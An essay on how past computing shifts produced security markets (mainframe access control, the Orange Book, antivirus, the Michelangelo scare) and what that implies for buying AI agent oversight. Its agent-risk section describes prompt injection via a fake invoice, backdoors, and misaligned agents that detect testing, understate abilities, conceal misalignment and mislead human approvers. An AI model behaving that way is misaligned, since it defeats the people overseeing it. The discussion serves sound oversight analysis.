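# How past computing shifts created security industries, and what that implies for AI oversight

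## Why computing changes create security markets, and what AI oversight is

Companies buy antivirus software, firewalls, laptop monitoring and many other security products from specialist firms. Several of these products appeared after a computing shift, which is a change in where and how people do their computing. For example, offices moved from shared mainframes to personal computers, and later from their own servers to rented cloud services. A security category is a kind of security product with its own name, competing sellers and a line in buyers' budgets.

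Many people in the industry expect the next computing shift to be AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Companies already sell products to secure and supervise these agents. Such products may become a large part of how people oversee powerful AI, so it matters what buyers will pay for and what they will ignore.

### The claim about computing shifts

In the usual account, a computing shift brings rapid adoption, then incidents, then a new security category. The fullest version is *Every Technology Wave Creates a Security Wave* (2026), by Adam Markowitz, chief executive of Drata, which automates compliance checks. In Markowitz's first act, bold companies adopt the technology and tell their security staff to get out of the way. In the second, incidents happen, regulators write rules and customers start asking questions before they sign contracts. In the third,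 a standalone product for security buyers emerges, usually from a company that had no part in creating the technology. Markowitz bases this on two cases, cloud services and endpoints (the laptops, phones and servers that staff use), and places AI late in the first act or very early in the second.

Investors give different versions of this account. *The defining AI security company* (2026), by an investor at the venture firm Work-Bench, describes early waves of start-ups that borrow the previous era's vocabulary, followed much later by the company that defines the category. By that account, the company that will define AI security probably does not exist yet. TechOperators' *The Endpoint Wars Just Restarted (Rise of the AI Agents)* ties each new round of endpoint products to a change in the "unit of work" on the machine, from files to program behaviour and now to goals that people give agents.

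Nearly everyone who makes the claim would gain if buyers believed it. Markowitz says of the coming category, "We intend to be in it." Rebholz, in *Agentic Decompression Sickness*, argues that agents have given security teams two years, while earlier shifts gave them decades, and closes by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Evoke Security's product. Menlo Ventures' *Security for Agents and Agents for Security* (2025) maps the new market and puts an asterisk beside the eight companies Menlo has funded. TechOperators is franker than most and gives some weight to a future in which agents run mainly on managed cloud platforms, the platforms' own controls are good enough, and the new endpoint market is smaller than investors assumed.

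This affects which cases people choose, though it doesn't make the claim false. Two shifts that each produced a very large security company are weak evidence for a rule about every shift.

Some evidence comes from outside the sales pitch. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked agent developers, businesses that use agents and security researchers for their views. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about them is holding back adoption. The second finding fits the three-act story poorly, because in that story people adopt the technology quickly and worry about security later.

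### Why protection is an odd thing to sell

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives an economic explanation for why protection comes late and from other firms. A computing platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have settled on one find it hard to switch. The early leader therefore tends to take most of the market, so companies gain more from speed than from care. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract users. Anderson concluded that shipping first and fixing the security some versions later is "perfectly rational behaviour" in such markets. Other firms can then sell the missing protection.

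Filling it is difficult because buyers can seldom tell whether a protective product works. A year without a successful attack may mean that the product stopped every attempt, or that nobody attacked. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one, to work out what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

Suppose half the security products on sale are worth 100 to a buyer, half are worth nothing, and buyers cannot tell them apart. The average product is worth 50, so buyers will pay at most 50. A good product costs 60 to make, so its maker loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only worthless products remain, the price falls to zero. The market loses the 40 of value that each good product would have created. Makers of good products could have stayed if at least 60 per cent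 of the products had been good, or if buyers had had a cheap and reliable test.

Akerlof's own model has a worse outcome, in which no cars sell even though buyers value each one 50% more than its owner does. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price.

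Akerlof also listed guarantees, brand names, and licences or certificates as things that keep real markets going. Anderson doubted that they work well in security. Managers buy from well-known companies partly because nobody gets fired for it, whatever they think of the product. When sellers pay for the evaluation behind a certificate, they can shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions.

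Ian Grigg, a financial cryptographer, disputes this premise. In *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008), he argues that sellers of security do not know how good their products are either, because only attackers really test them. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes the same argument against Anderson by name. It quotes research by the analyst firm Forrester, in which nearly every company rated its own controls as equally effective although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. That shows ignorance among buyers, which both sides accept, but it is not evidence about what sellers know. The remedy depends on whether sellers know the quality of their products. If they do, a guarantee or an honest certificate can inform buyers, but if nobody does, someone first has to find a way to measure it.

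Even perfect information would not solve the problem of externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than the one deciding how much to spend on preventing them. Anderson takes an example from the economist Hal Varian: a computer user might gladly spend $100 on antivirus software for protection, but hardly $1 on software that stops the machine from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. If a product costs $60 and would save its buyer $20 and strangers $500, a buyer who knows all three figures will still decline it.

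Liability can change that calculation. Anderson reports that American banks had to prove a customer wrong in a dispute over a cash-machine withdrawal, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security than the European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had reason to spend the money well. Varian proposed applying the same principle to flooding attacks by charging the cost to the operators of the networks the traffic comes from, who would then press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

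### Legible risks

These arguments suggest which dangers a market will handle without much help. A legible risk is one that passes four tests:

- the harm falls on the buyer;
- the buyer notices it soon;
- someone can trace it to a cause;
- someone can show that it falls when the buyer uses a product.

This is a working definition for comparing these cases, not a standard term among economists or security firms. A case that fails the harm test involves an externality. The other tests concern what buyers can learn about a product. When they can learn little, low-quality products can drive out good ones, which economists call a lemons problem.

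A virus that wipes an office's files does well on all of these tests, since the office can count infections before and after it installs a product. A virus that uses the office's computers to flood a stranger's website mainly harms someone else, and the office may never notice. Slow theft of design documents hurts the owner badly but can go on for years before anyone notices. Most risks do well on some tests and only partly pass others.

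The word "legible" has an earlier use in AI safety. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and argues that they are unlikely to release a system while such a problem is clearly unsolved. Commenters objected that leaders do release systems despite problems they understand. The four tests allow for this, because an executive can fully understand a risk and still not pay to reduce it when someone else will bear the harm.

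### AI agents and what overseeing them involves

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software, called scaffolding, that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of actions at its own discretion. For example, an agent can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot drafts one and leaves a person to decide whether to send it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) defines agents by four properties: they work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things outside themselves, and handle tasks that are not fully specified. In practice, the index required at least three tool uses in a row without step-by-step instructions, and the ability to alter files or data on a computer.

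An AI agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, might read incoming invoices, check them against orders and instruct the bank. Oversight starts before the agent runs, with a decision about what it can access. It needs the accounts system and one bank account, but not the payroll. It also needs its own credentials, so that the bank's records show that the agent made a payment and who authorised it. Every step should go into a log that the agent cannot edit. While the agent works, another program can compare its behaviour with its usual pattern, and a person can approve any payment above a set sum. The company also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, and a way to reverse payments that should not have gone out.

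These measures follow the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its current task needs), interruptibility and human oversight. Some already have workable tools, while others, especially those for groups of interacting agents, are still being researched. Oversight tooling means products and services that let people see, test, limit or stop what an AI system does. AI safety researchers as well as security firms make the case for selling it. For example, Hobbhahn, whose organisation builds such tools, compares their prospects in *The case for AGI safety products* to IT security's 5 to 10 per cent share of the IT market.

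Buyers have little public information about safety when they first choose an agent. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations specific to the agent. The researchers read documents and did not test the products, so an agent may have safeguards that its developer never described. Buyers comparing products would still have little way of knowing about them.

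### Three kinds of risk from agents

Outsiders can attack an agent, typically through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A fake invoice might carry hidden text telling the payment agent to use a new bank account. Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Such attacks are the risk closest to ordinary computer security because they involve an intruder, a victim and a loss.

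An agent can also make costly mistakes with no attacker involved, such as misreading a decimal point or paying the same invoice twice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the scientific assessment that no combination of current methods eliminates such failures, and that agents leave people less chance to step in before the harm is done.

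Another threat is a misaligned agent that hides what it does. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. NIST's request covers models that threaten security even though nobody has tampered with them, because they meet a target literally while defeating its purpose or because they pursue misaligned objectives. Concealment makes this threat much harder to deal with. The *Singapore Consensus* calls behaviour that undermines human control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may then understate their abilities or conceal their misalignment. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, so people may struggle to verify the checks.

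These kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A wrong payment looks the same at the bank whether a thief, a mistake or the agent's hidden aim caused it, and only a trustworthy record of the agent's steps will show the cause. Narrow permissions limit the damage in every case. Human approval is less dependable. It catches a mistake if the agent describes the payment honestly, but an agent with reason to mislead the approver may get a wrong payment through.

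### The dates to compare

Claims about how quickly security follows a computing shift depend heavily on where the counting starts and stops.

| Source | Shift | Counted from | Counted to | Gap stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebholz | Personal computers | Arrival in offices, mid-1980s | Naming of a new endpoint category, 2013 | About 30 years |
| Rebholz | Cloud | Launch of Amazon's cloud, mid-2000s | Founding of Wiz, a cloud security company, 2020 | About 20 years |
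| *The defining AI security company* | Cloud | Amazon's first cloud services | Founding of Wiz, 2020 | About 14 years |
| Drata | Cloud | Amazon's access controls, 2011 | Founding of Wiz, 2020 | Roughly a decade |
| Rebholz | AI agents | Launch of the coding tool Cursor, 2023 | Adoption, with security still to mature | About 2 years |

For the cloud, the same end point gives three different gaps, and Rebholz's dates give about 15 years rather than 20. The two-year figure for agents measures the time to adoption, not the time to mature security, so comparing it with 20 or 30 years makes the contrast look much sharper than the dates support.

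A fair comparison needs the same five dates for every case:

- Wide use of the technology: when ordinary organisations, beyond the early adopters, came to depend on it.
- First product: when someone first sold a protection for it, whether or not that product lasted.
- Trigger incident: the attack or failure that people credit with making buyers pay.
- Naming of the category: when a seller, buyer or analyst coined the name that stuck.
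- Consolidation: when a few firms began to buy, copy or outlast the other sellers.

The trigger incident needs the most care, because people usually credit an incident with starting a market only afterwards, and they often have something to sell. A market's name is easier to date, but it can mislead by coming into use before the market develops. TechOperators notes that analysts are already using a name for the newest endpoint products, ahead of the revenue.

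## Mainframe access control and the Orange Book

Early mainframes, large central computers shared by a whole organisation, ran one job after another. Users handed in punched cards and collected printouts later, so a locked door protected most of what was on the machine. Time-sharing changed this by letting many people use the same computer at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data side by side in memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that MIT had a system for 24 simultaneous users by 1963. By the end of the decade, IBM was supplying time-sharing software to ordinary customers.

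### Students, SHARE and the first products

The University of Illinois at Chicago began using IBM's time-sharing software around 1969, and undergraduates soon found ways to crash the machine. Barry Schrager, who helped run the university's computer centre, recalled this period in *An Interview with Barry Schrager* (Yost, 2012). Students liked to invite Eberhard Klemens, one of Schrager's programmers, to press Enter on their keyboard and bring the whole system down. Klemens eventually agreed to copy the machine's memory and tell them whether their trick would have worked, so they no longer had to crash the system to prove it. Other students overwrote professors' class data and graduate students' research, by accident or on purpose.

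IBM's software offered only a password for each file. It stored the passwords unencrypted in a file called PASSWORD, and anyone who submitted a batch job had to give the operator the password on paper. Klemens therefore wrote code that intercepted any attempt by a program to open, delete or rename a file, and worked out the permissions from the file's name. A hash sign after the owner's ID let everyone read the file but only the owner change it, while a dollar sign let only the owner do either.

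In 1972 Schrager started a security project within SHARE, an association of IBM customers. In its 1974 requirements paper, the project asked for protection by default, meaning that nobody could open a file until a rule allowed it, and for rules that covered whole groups of users or files at once. Schrager argued that administrators forget files, and that with default protection someone who needs a forgotten file will complain, whereas without it anyone can read the file.

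IBM released RACF, the Resource Access Control Facility, in 1976. It met neither request, and administrators had to choose and list the files to protect. Schrager blames an IBM survey that asked customers how much of their data they would protect if the cost rose with the amount protected. He heard two versions of the answer, 20 per cent and 5 per cent, and either would have encouraged IBM to build a product for a small share of the data.

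Schrager wrote a prototype in his basement to show that fuller protection was practical. The university's foundation declined to back it, and General Electric's time-sharing business preferred RACF. London Life, a Canadian insurer, offered to provide computer time and cover expenses. Early in 1978 Schrager, Klemens and their colleague Scott Krueger spent about six weeks there turning the prototype into a product, ACF2, and founded a company, SKK, to sell it.

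General Motors soon had both products running. Its Delco division had protected 3 per cent of its data after 18 months with RACF, while Pontiac protected all of its data within three months with ACF2. Delco had reached 4 per cent when the company's auditors wrote to every division that they considered that level inadequate and 100 per cent adequate. The remaining divisions chose ACF2. One of the auditors later told Schrager that General Motors had mainly wanted to push IBM into fixing RACF.

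### What happens when a program opens a file

When a payroll clerk's program asks to open a file called, say, PRODUCTION.PAYROLL.MAY, ACF2 intercepts the request before the operating system grants it. The clerk has already signed on with a user ID and password, so ACF2 can identify the requester. It then finds the rule whose pattern matches the file's name, in this case one for all files whose names begin with PRODUCTION.PAYROLL, and checks whether that rule allows this clerk the requested access. The rule might let the clerk read the file but not change it. If no rule matches, ACF2 denies access, whereas the first version of RACF would have allowed it.

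ACF2 also kept a journal of who had opened what, and new customers started by using this journal. Pontiac's security officer could recognise an entry as a colleague checking the stock of car radios, and approve that kind of access.

Top Secret, a third product, stored its rules by user, whereas RACF and ACF2 stored theirs by file. A Top Secret administrator could see at once everything that one clerk could open, but had to search every user's record to find out who could change the payroll. With RACF and ACF2, listing one clerk's access was the harder task.

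### How the market grew and consolidated

RACF came about seven years after IBM's time-sharing software, with no famous incident to trigger it. Schrager attributes most of the later demand to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which he says required American companies with international business to protect their financial data. SKK had not lobbied for the law, and Schrager called it "a gift". The Federal Reserve adopted ACF2, and banks followed. The Central Intelligence Agency also bought it, partly to learn how to break into sites that used it. The agency found a way around the product but would not tell Schrager the method, because it might want to use it.

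SKK had about 60 per cent of the market by the end of 1986, Schrager told Yost, but its rivals were by then giving their products away. CGA Allan had bought Top Secret's maker in 1981. Computer Associates, a large seller of mainframe software, acquired the product a few years later and offered it free to customers who already used its other programs. IBM rebuilt RACF with default protection and group rules, and let its sales staff offer it for free.

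Schrager disliked Computer Associates' practices and would not take its calls. On the last day of 1986, SKK instead sold itself for $27 million to UCCEL, which had a full range of mainframe products except security. About six months later Computer Associates bought UCCEL, and so owned both ACF2 and Top Secret. By 2012 Schrager put RACF's share at 75 per cent and the combined share of the other two at 25 per cent.

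Schrager owned just over half of SKK and was recalling events from decades earlier, so these market shares are rough. But *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 National Academies report, names the same three products as the leaders. It found that sales were growing slowly because most organisations that needed such software already had it. According to one market analyst, most of the remaining buyers were required by federal or state regulations to install security controls.

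### The government tries to create a stronger market

The armed forces had a harder problem than General Motors did. Pontiac's users were all employees, and its security officer knew many of them. The US Air Force's airlift command wanted to let people without security clearance use the mainframe that held plans for classified missions. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference that on such a machine users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". Schrager, who worked on the commercial side, never saw Peters's paper. A panel that reported to the Air Force in 1972 found that teams hired to break into existing systems had always succeeded. It estimated that the lack of a safe shared system was costing the Air Force $100 million a year.

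At first the Department of Defense paid research contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official there, moved it towards a plan in which the government would publish security criteria, test commercial products against them, and buy the ones that passed (Lipner, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). A new centre opened at the NSA in 1981 to do the testing, which was free to vendors. It published its criteria in 1983 in an orange cover, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as an official standard. Official ratings could also have helped private buyers. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), most of them could not choose security products wisely, which left them exposed to a market for lemons.

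The Orange Book had seven classes, each including the requirements of the class below it. The counts here come from Lipner's table of 76 completed evaluations.

| Class | Name | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None; the product failed to reach a higher class | Not listed |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
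| C2 | Controlled access protection | A log that ties actions to individual users | 32 |
| B1 | Labelled security protection | Secrecy labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy and a search for hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | A small, separate core that checks every access | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | Mathematical proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

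The biggest step was from C2 to B1. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who can open it, but a program normally has all the permissions of the person running it. If an officer runs a borrowed map program with hidden code, the program can copy the officer's secret files into a file that anyone can read.

Mandatory control closes this gap. The system puts a secrecy label on every user and file and enforces two rules that users cannot waive. A program cannot read anything labelled above its user's clearance, and it cannot write to anything labelled below what it is reading. The map program could still read the secret file, but the system would block the copy. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, turned these rules into a mathematical model in the 1970s.

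Practical systems needed exceptions. The program that runs a shared printer, for example, has to read top-secret documents and write unclassified ones to the print queue, so designers had to exempt it from the second rule and check it separately. Programs could also leak information without writing anything. Many systems prevent anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A top-secret program could therefore open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, and an accomplice could pick up the message by repeatedly trying to change the file. Developers found they could slow down these "covert channels" but not remove them all.

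### What an A1 proof covered

For an A1 rating, a vendor began with a mathematical model such as Bell and LaPadula's. Their main theorem shows by induction that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every change it allows leads to another secure state. The vendor then wrote a formal specification of the system's design and used proof software approved by the NSA's centre to show that the specification satisfied the model.

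The proof did not cover the code that ran. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", since one team could prove a design while another wrote a program that departed from it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the practice. He thought that looking for flaws in the design would bring benefits soonest, because vendors changed their products faster than anyone could prove them, and proofs about code were worthless if the specification was wrong.

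The labor required also ruled out proving the code correct. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that trained specialists on one early project verified two to six lines a day, and that fewer than 200 people had the skill. The security core of one planned A1 system ran to almost 50,000 statements. If each statement took as long as a line, a single specialist working 250 days a year would have needed between 33 and 100 years to verify it.

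In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the model with an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every label to the bottom level. He argued that this system satisfies Bell and LaPadula's theorem but protects nothing. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model.

### Few products and fewer sales

The centre's staff expected vendors to pass at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move on to the higher classes. They described B1 as mandatory access control with "training wheels". Few vendors went beyond B1. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

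Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer system, was the first to reach A1, in 1985. It sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at best 5 per cent to the market for a B3 system. The company dropped the proofs and aimed for B3.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) came close to selling a second A1 operating system. Its VAX security kernel was a small core that would control everything else on the company's VAX computers. Work began in 1981, and the developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. By the time customers started full trials in late 1989, the hardware was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer models, the kernel could not connect to an Ethernet network, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to individual workstations. DEC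 cancelled it in 1990 after Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that the company would lose less by cancelling than by selling an unprofitable product.

IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems instead of continuing to market it. Trusted Information Systems was a consulting firm that Walker had founded, and it later sold firewalls.

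### "C2 by '92"

Because so few products had high ratings, the government turned to lower ratings. In 1987 a federal committee ordered agencies to use C2 systems for national security information by 1992, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The National Academies describe a broader order that also covered contractors and sensitive unclassified data.

The policy seems to have met its own goals. Vendors completed 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998, peaking at 17 in 1994. Most submitted their standard operating systems, so government customers eventually found it hard to buy an operating system without a C2 rating. Individual log-ins, file permissions and audit logs are now ordinary features, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

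An Orange Book rating could apply to a computer configured in a way that few people would want to use. In 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT held its C2 rating only on a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began exposing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products turned out to fare no better under attack than others. Lipner gives no figures for this. The comparison is also weak evidence about A1 systems, because hardly anyone had one to attack. It is still a serious result for C2 and B1, where vendors had spent years producing design documents that evaluators wanted but their own developers did not use.

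By then the Orange Book was in decline. European countries had their own criteria, so American vendors had to pass two evaluations to sell in both places. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both sets. It largely followed the European practice of rating a product's security features separately from the evidence that they work, so a simple device could earn a high rating for reliability. By 2014, 17 countries carried out these evaluations and nine more accepted the results. The members had concluded that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit, and were replacing it with narrower tests of specific features. That year the American branch said that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, was not worth the cost.

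### Why stronger systems did not sell

Some of the people involved thought there were buyers. Members of DEC's team believed the VAX kernel had enough potential users. Roger Schell, who had led much of the Air Force's research and became the centre's deputy director, went on to run companies selling high-assurance systems (Yost 2012, *An Interview with Roger R. Schell*). In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, the centre's former chief scientist, recalls many government contracts that called for A1 even where B1 would have been enough. One called for A2, a class that existed only in drafts, so that the system would not become obsolete.

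Requests like these often failed. When Honeywell's Multics became the first B2 product, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, because a requirement that only one supplier could meet would be anticompetitive. A vendor that invested early to reach a higher class could therefore lose the advantage because no other vendor had reached it. The Air Force also dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product met it. The National Academies committee found that, of 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989, 13 required access controls and six required auditing. Schaefer could not even persuade the centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use a product that the centre had rated.

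Schaefer puts much of the blame on the evaluations. The criteria contained terms that their own drafters understood differently, and settling what a requirement meant could take from weeks to years. Each ruling tended to add new requirements, which staff called "criteria creep". IBM's RACF, which early drafts had given as an example of C2, received only C1. Schaefer says this was because IBM let customers turn off the audit log to save computing time. Lipner remembers a different reason: RACF did not stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones, and IBM thought the fix would slow the machine too much. ACF2 included that protection and earned a C2.

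By 1990 the centre was finishing about five evaluations a year, and ratings often arrived after a newer version had replaced the product. This helped create what MacKenzie and Pottinger call a vicious circle. Secure systems reached the market late and at a high price, so customers bought newer, cheaper ones, and low sales pushed the price up further. Delay did the most damage to products that had few customers to begin with. Vendors also complained bitterly about C2 evaluations, but they kept submitting products because government customers wanted their ordinary operating systems.

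Export controls probably mattered less. Lipner said the export rules for B3 and A1 systems would have interfered with many sales of the VAX kernel, even to close NATO allies. But those rules cannot explain the weak demand within the United States, where Honeywell and DEC could sell freely.

A better explanation is that the higher classes solved a problem few customers had. The armed forces mainly wanted to stop people from reading secrets. Banks were more worried about someone altering their records, and they had no system of clearances and labels for mandatory controls to enforce. Companies mostly wanted the kind of features in the C classes, which products like ACF2 already provided.

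Even military users struggled with mandatory controls. ADEPT-50, an early system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, raised the label of a saved file to match the most secret file the user had opened in that session. People would then find that they could no longer open the file they had saved. In a later Navy experiment with secure email, a system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable.

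Lipner concludes that the Orange Book led researchers and vendors into "blind alleys", including mandatory controls, formal models of those controls and excessive documentation. Schaefer still defends the seven classes and regards the commercial systems that won as bloated, untested and easier to break into than ever. Both had a stake in the outcome: Lipner was the manager who cancelled the VAX kernel, and Schaefer helped write the criteria. Schaefer may well be right that B2 and A1 systems were harder to attack, but that would not have made them easier to use or given a bank a reason to buy one, and the sales figures support Lipner on demand.

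## Antivirus software for personal computers

Personal computers arrived in offices without the protections that mainframes had gained. MS-DOS, the operating system on most IBM-compatible machines, let any program change any file, and people carried programs from one machine to another on floppy disks. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or onto other disks, and these machines had little to stop it. Antivirus software finds viruses and removes them.

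### How a scanner finds a virus

Early antivirus companies worked from captured samples. An analyst who received an infected disk took the virus apart and picked out a signature, a string of bytes that appeared in every copy of the virus and, ideally, in no legitimate program. The company added the signature to a list and sent customers the new list on a disk. The customer's scanner then checked for every signature on the list in each program file and in the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer runs first when it starts. If the scanner found a match, it warned the user and tried to remove the virus.

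Good signatures took work to find, and competitors could easily copy them. Ross Greenberg, who wrote one of the first antivirus programs, recalls in CRN's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front* that companies added signatures for nonexistent viruses to their lists to recognise stolen copies. Greenberg added a made-up virus called Capon, which was an acquaintance's surname.

A scanner of this kind recognises only viruses that somebody has already caught, so virus writers can evade it by altering their work. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gives a toy example of a virus whose first line is 1234567. A scanner that looks for that line will catch every copy until the author changes the line to 123456. Cohen also sketches a virus that disguises itself by adding random, meaningless statements to each new copy. Viruses that changed their own appearance reached the public in the early 1990s.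 Greenberg says these viruses gave their writers an advantage for only a few weeks, because rival antivirus developers pooled their work.

### Cohen's proof

A cleverer program might do without signatures and recognise any virus by examining its code. Cohen proved that no program can do this perfectly. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D answers "virus" if the program infects others and "not a virus" if it doesn't, and D is never wrong. A virus writer can then build a program, CV, that uses D as follows:

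1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

For any virus detector D, a program CV can be written to spread only if D classifies it as not a virus. D is then always wrong about CV, because CV never spreads if D classifies it as a virus and does spread if D classifies it as not a virus. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

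Detecting viruses by watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, has the same difficulty. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. To tell this use from a harmful one, a monitor would have to judge the text given to the compiler, and the proof applies to that judgement too.

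The proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A program that called everything a virus would catch every virus but be useless. Cohen suggested tolerating some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise argues for methods that work well in practice even if nothing can work in theory. Scanners missed most of the viruses that got past them because nobody had yet written signatures for new viruses, not because of the contradiction in the proof. Customers therefore needed regular updates, which the companies could sell every year.

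### From Brain to Michelangelo

Amjad and Basit Alvi, brothers who ran a computer business in Lahore, wrote Brain, the first virus for the IBM personal computer, in 1986. Amjad Alvi told TRT World's *The making of the first computer virus* (2019) that a charity wanted a patient-records program but was paying very little, so he put Brain on its disk and warned the staff not to share it. The virus sat in the boot sector and contained the brothers' phone number, and the first person to call was a student journalist in Miami. TRT World cites estimates that Brain had infected more than 100,000 computers by 1989, but doesn't say who made the estimates.

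The first products followed in 1987. The German company G Data released one for the Atari ST, and programmers in Czechoslovakia wrote NOD, which is still on sale. Greenberg released Flushot Plus in the United States. In California, John McAfee read about Brain in a newspaper, wrote a program to counter it and posted it on an electronic bulletin board. McAfee told TRT World that it had a million users two weeks later, which is hard to believe for a dial-up service in the 1980s.

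Antivirus software was a small business for several years. The Morris worm of 1988 made computer attacks famous, but it spread between networked Unix machines, which antivirus products for personal computers did not protect. In a study of the industry, Zeltser (2005) describes the typical customer of 1990 as a technical specialist who needed a scanner only on the one or two machines that handled the most disks.

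In February 1991, Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus developer, found the virus that changed this. According to *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (Cluley, 2012), it spread when someone left an infected floppy disk in a computer overnight and switched the machine on the next morning. The virus copied itself to the hard disk, and from there to every writable floppy used in the machine. Each 6 March, it would overwrite much of the hard disk. It was named Michelangelo because a friend of Riordan's, who was born on 6 March, mentioned that it was also the artist's birthday.

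News of the Michelangelo virus spread because respectable companies had been shipping it. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a day-by-day timeline, records that Leading Edge sent out up to 500 infected computers in December 1991 and Da Vinci Systems sent out about 900 infected disks the following month. Intel, which also sold antivirus software, stopped shipping a network program on 2 March 1992 after finding the virus in 839 packages.

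### Five million machines

On 11 February Reuters, citing McAfee, reported that the Michelangelo virus was on five million computers worldwide. McAfee later said that he had offered reporters a range of 50,000 to five million and told them to take their pick. According to Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, he based the projection on a study that found the virus on 15 per cent of computers at 600 sites. That finding is hard to reconcile with what McAfee told another news agency in January, that Michelangelo made up 14 per cent of infection reports, because 14 per cent of reported infections is far fewer computers than 14 per cent of all computers.

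After 6 March, reporters went looking for victims. Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* (2012) adds a count from one university.

| Figure | Computers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee's estimate, as Reuters reported it, 11 February | 5 million infected worldwide | Rosenberger |
| McAfee on the *Today* show, 2 March | More than 1 million infected | Rosenberger |
| Forecast by Charles Rutstein, a security association researcher | No more than 10,000 infected worldwide | Smith |
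| Count by Associated Press and *USA Today* reporters | A few thousand affected worldwide | Smith |
| McAfee's estimate after the event | 10,000 hit worldwide | Smith |
| AT&T | 2 of about 250,000 lost data | Rosenberger |
| Boston University | 3 cases among 2,000 | Vice |

Even McAfee's later figure of 10,000 victims was mostly extrapolation. He counted the calls he received and guessed that the callers made up 5 per cent of all victims, which implies about 500 calls.

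McAfee and several journalists argued that the damage was small because the warnings had worked. The warnings must have helped somewhat, since Symantec said that more than 250,000 people had obtained its free Michelangelo remover. But people who scanned their computers in time would have found the virus and could have reported it. In early March McAfee was receiving about 120 reports a day from around the world. At that rate, there would have been about 7,200 reports in two months, and each would have had to represent about 700 computers for the total to reach five million. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a statistical study of a large, stable group of computers by IBM researchers, also found surprisingly few infected machines in well-protected businesses.

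### Who gained from the scare

*Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992) reports that the discount retailer Egghead said its antivirus sales rose by 3,000 per cent, and that a Norton executive reported a fivefold increase. McAfee would not give Quittner sales figures. Smith reports that his company had sold more than seven million copies of its scanner and expected revenue of more than $20 million that year.

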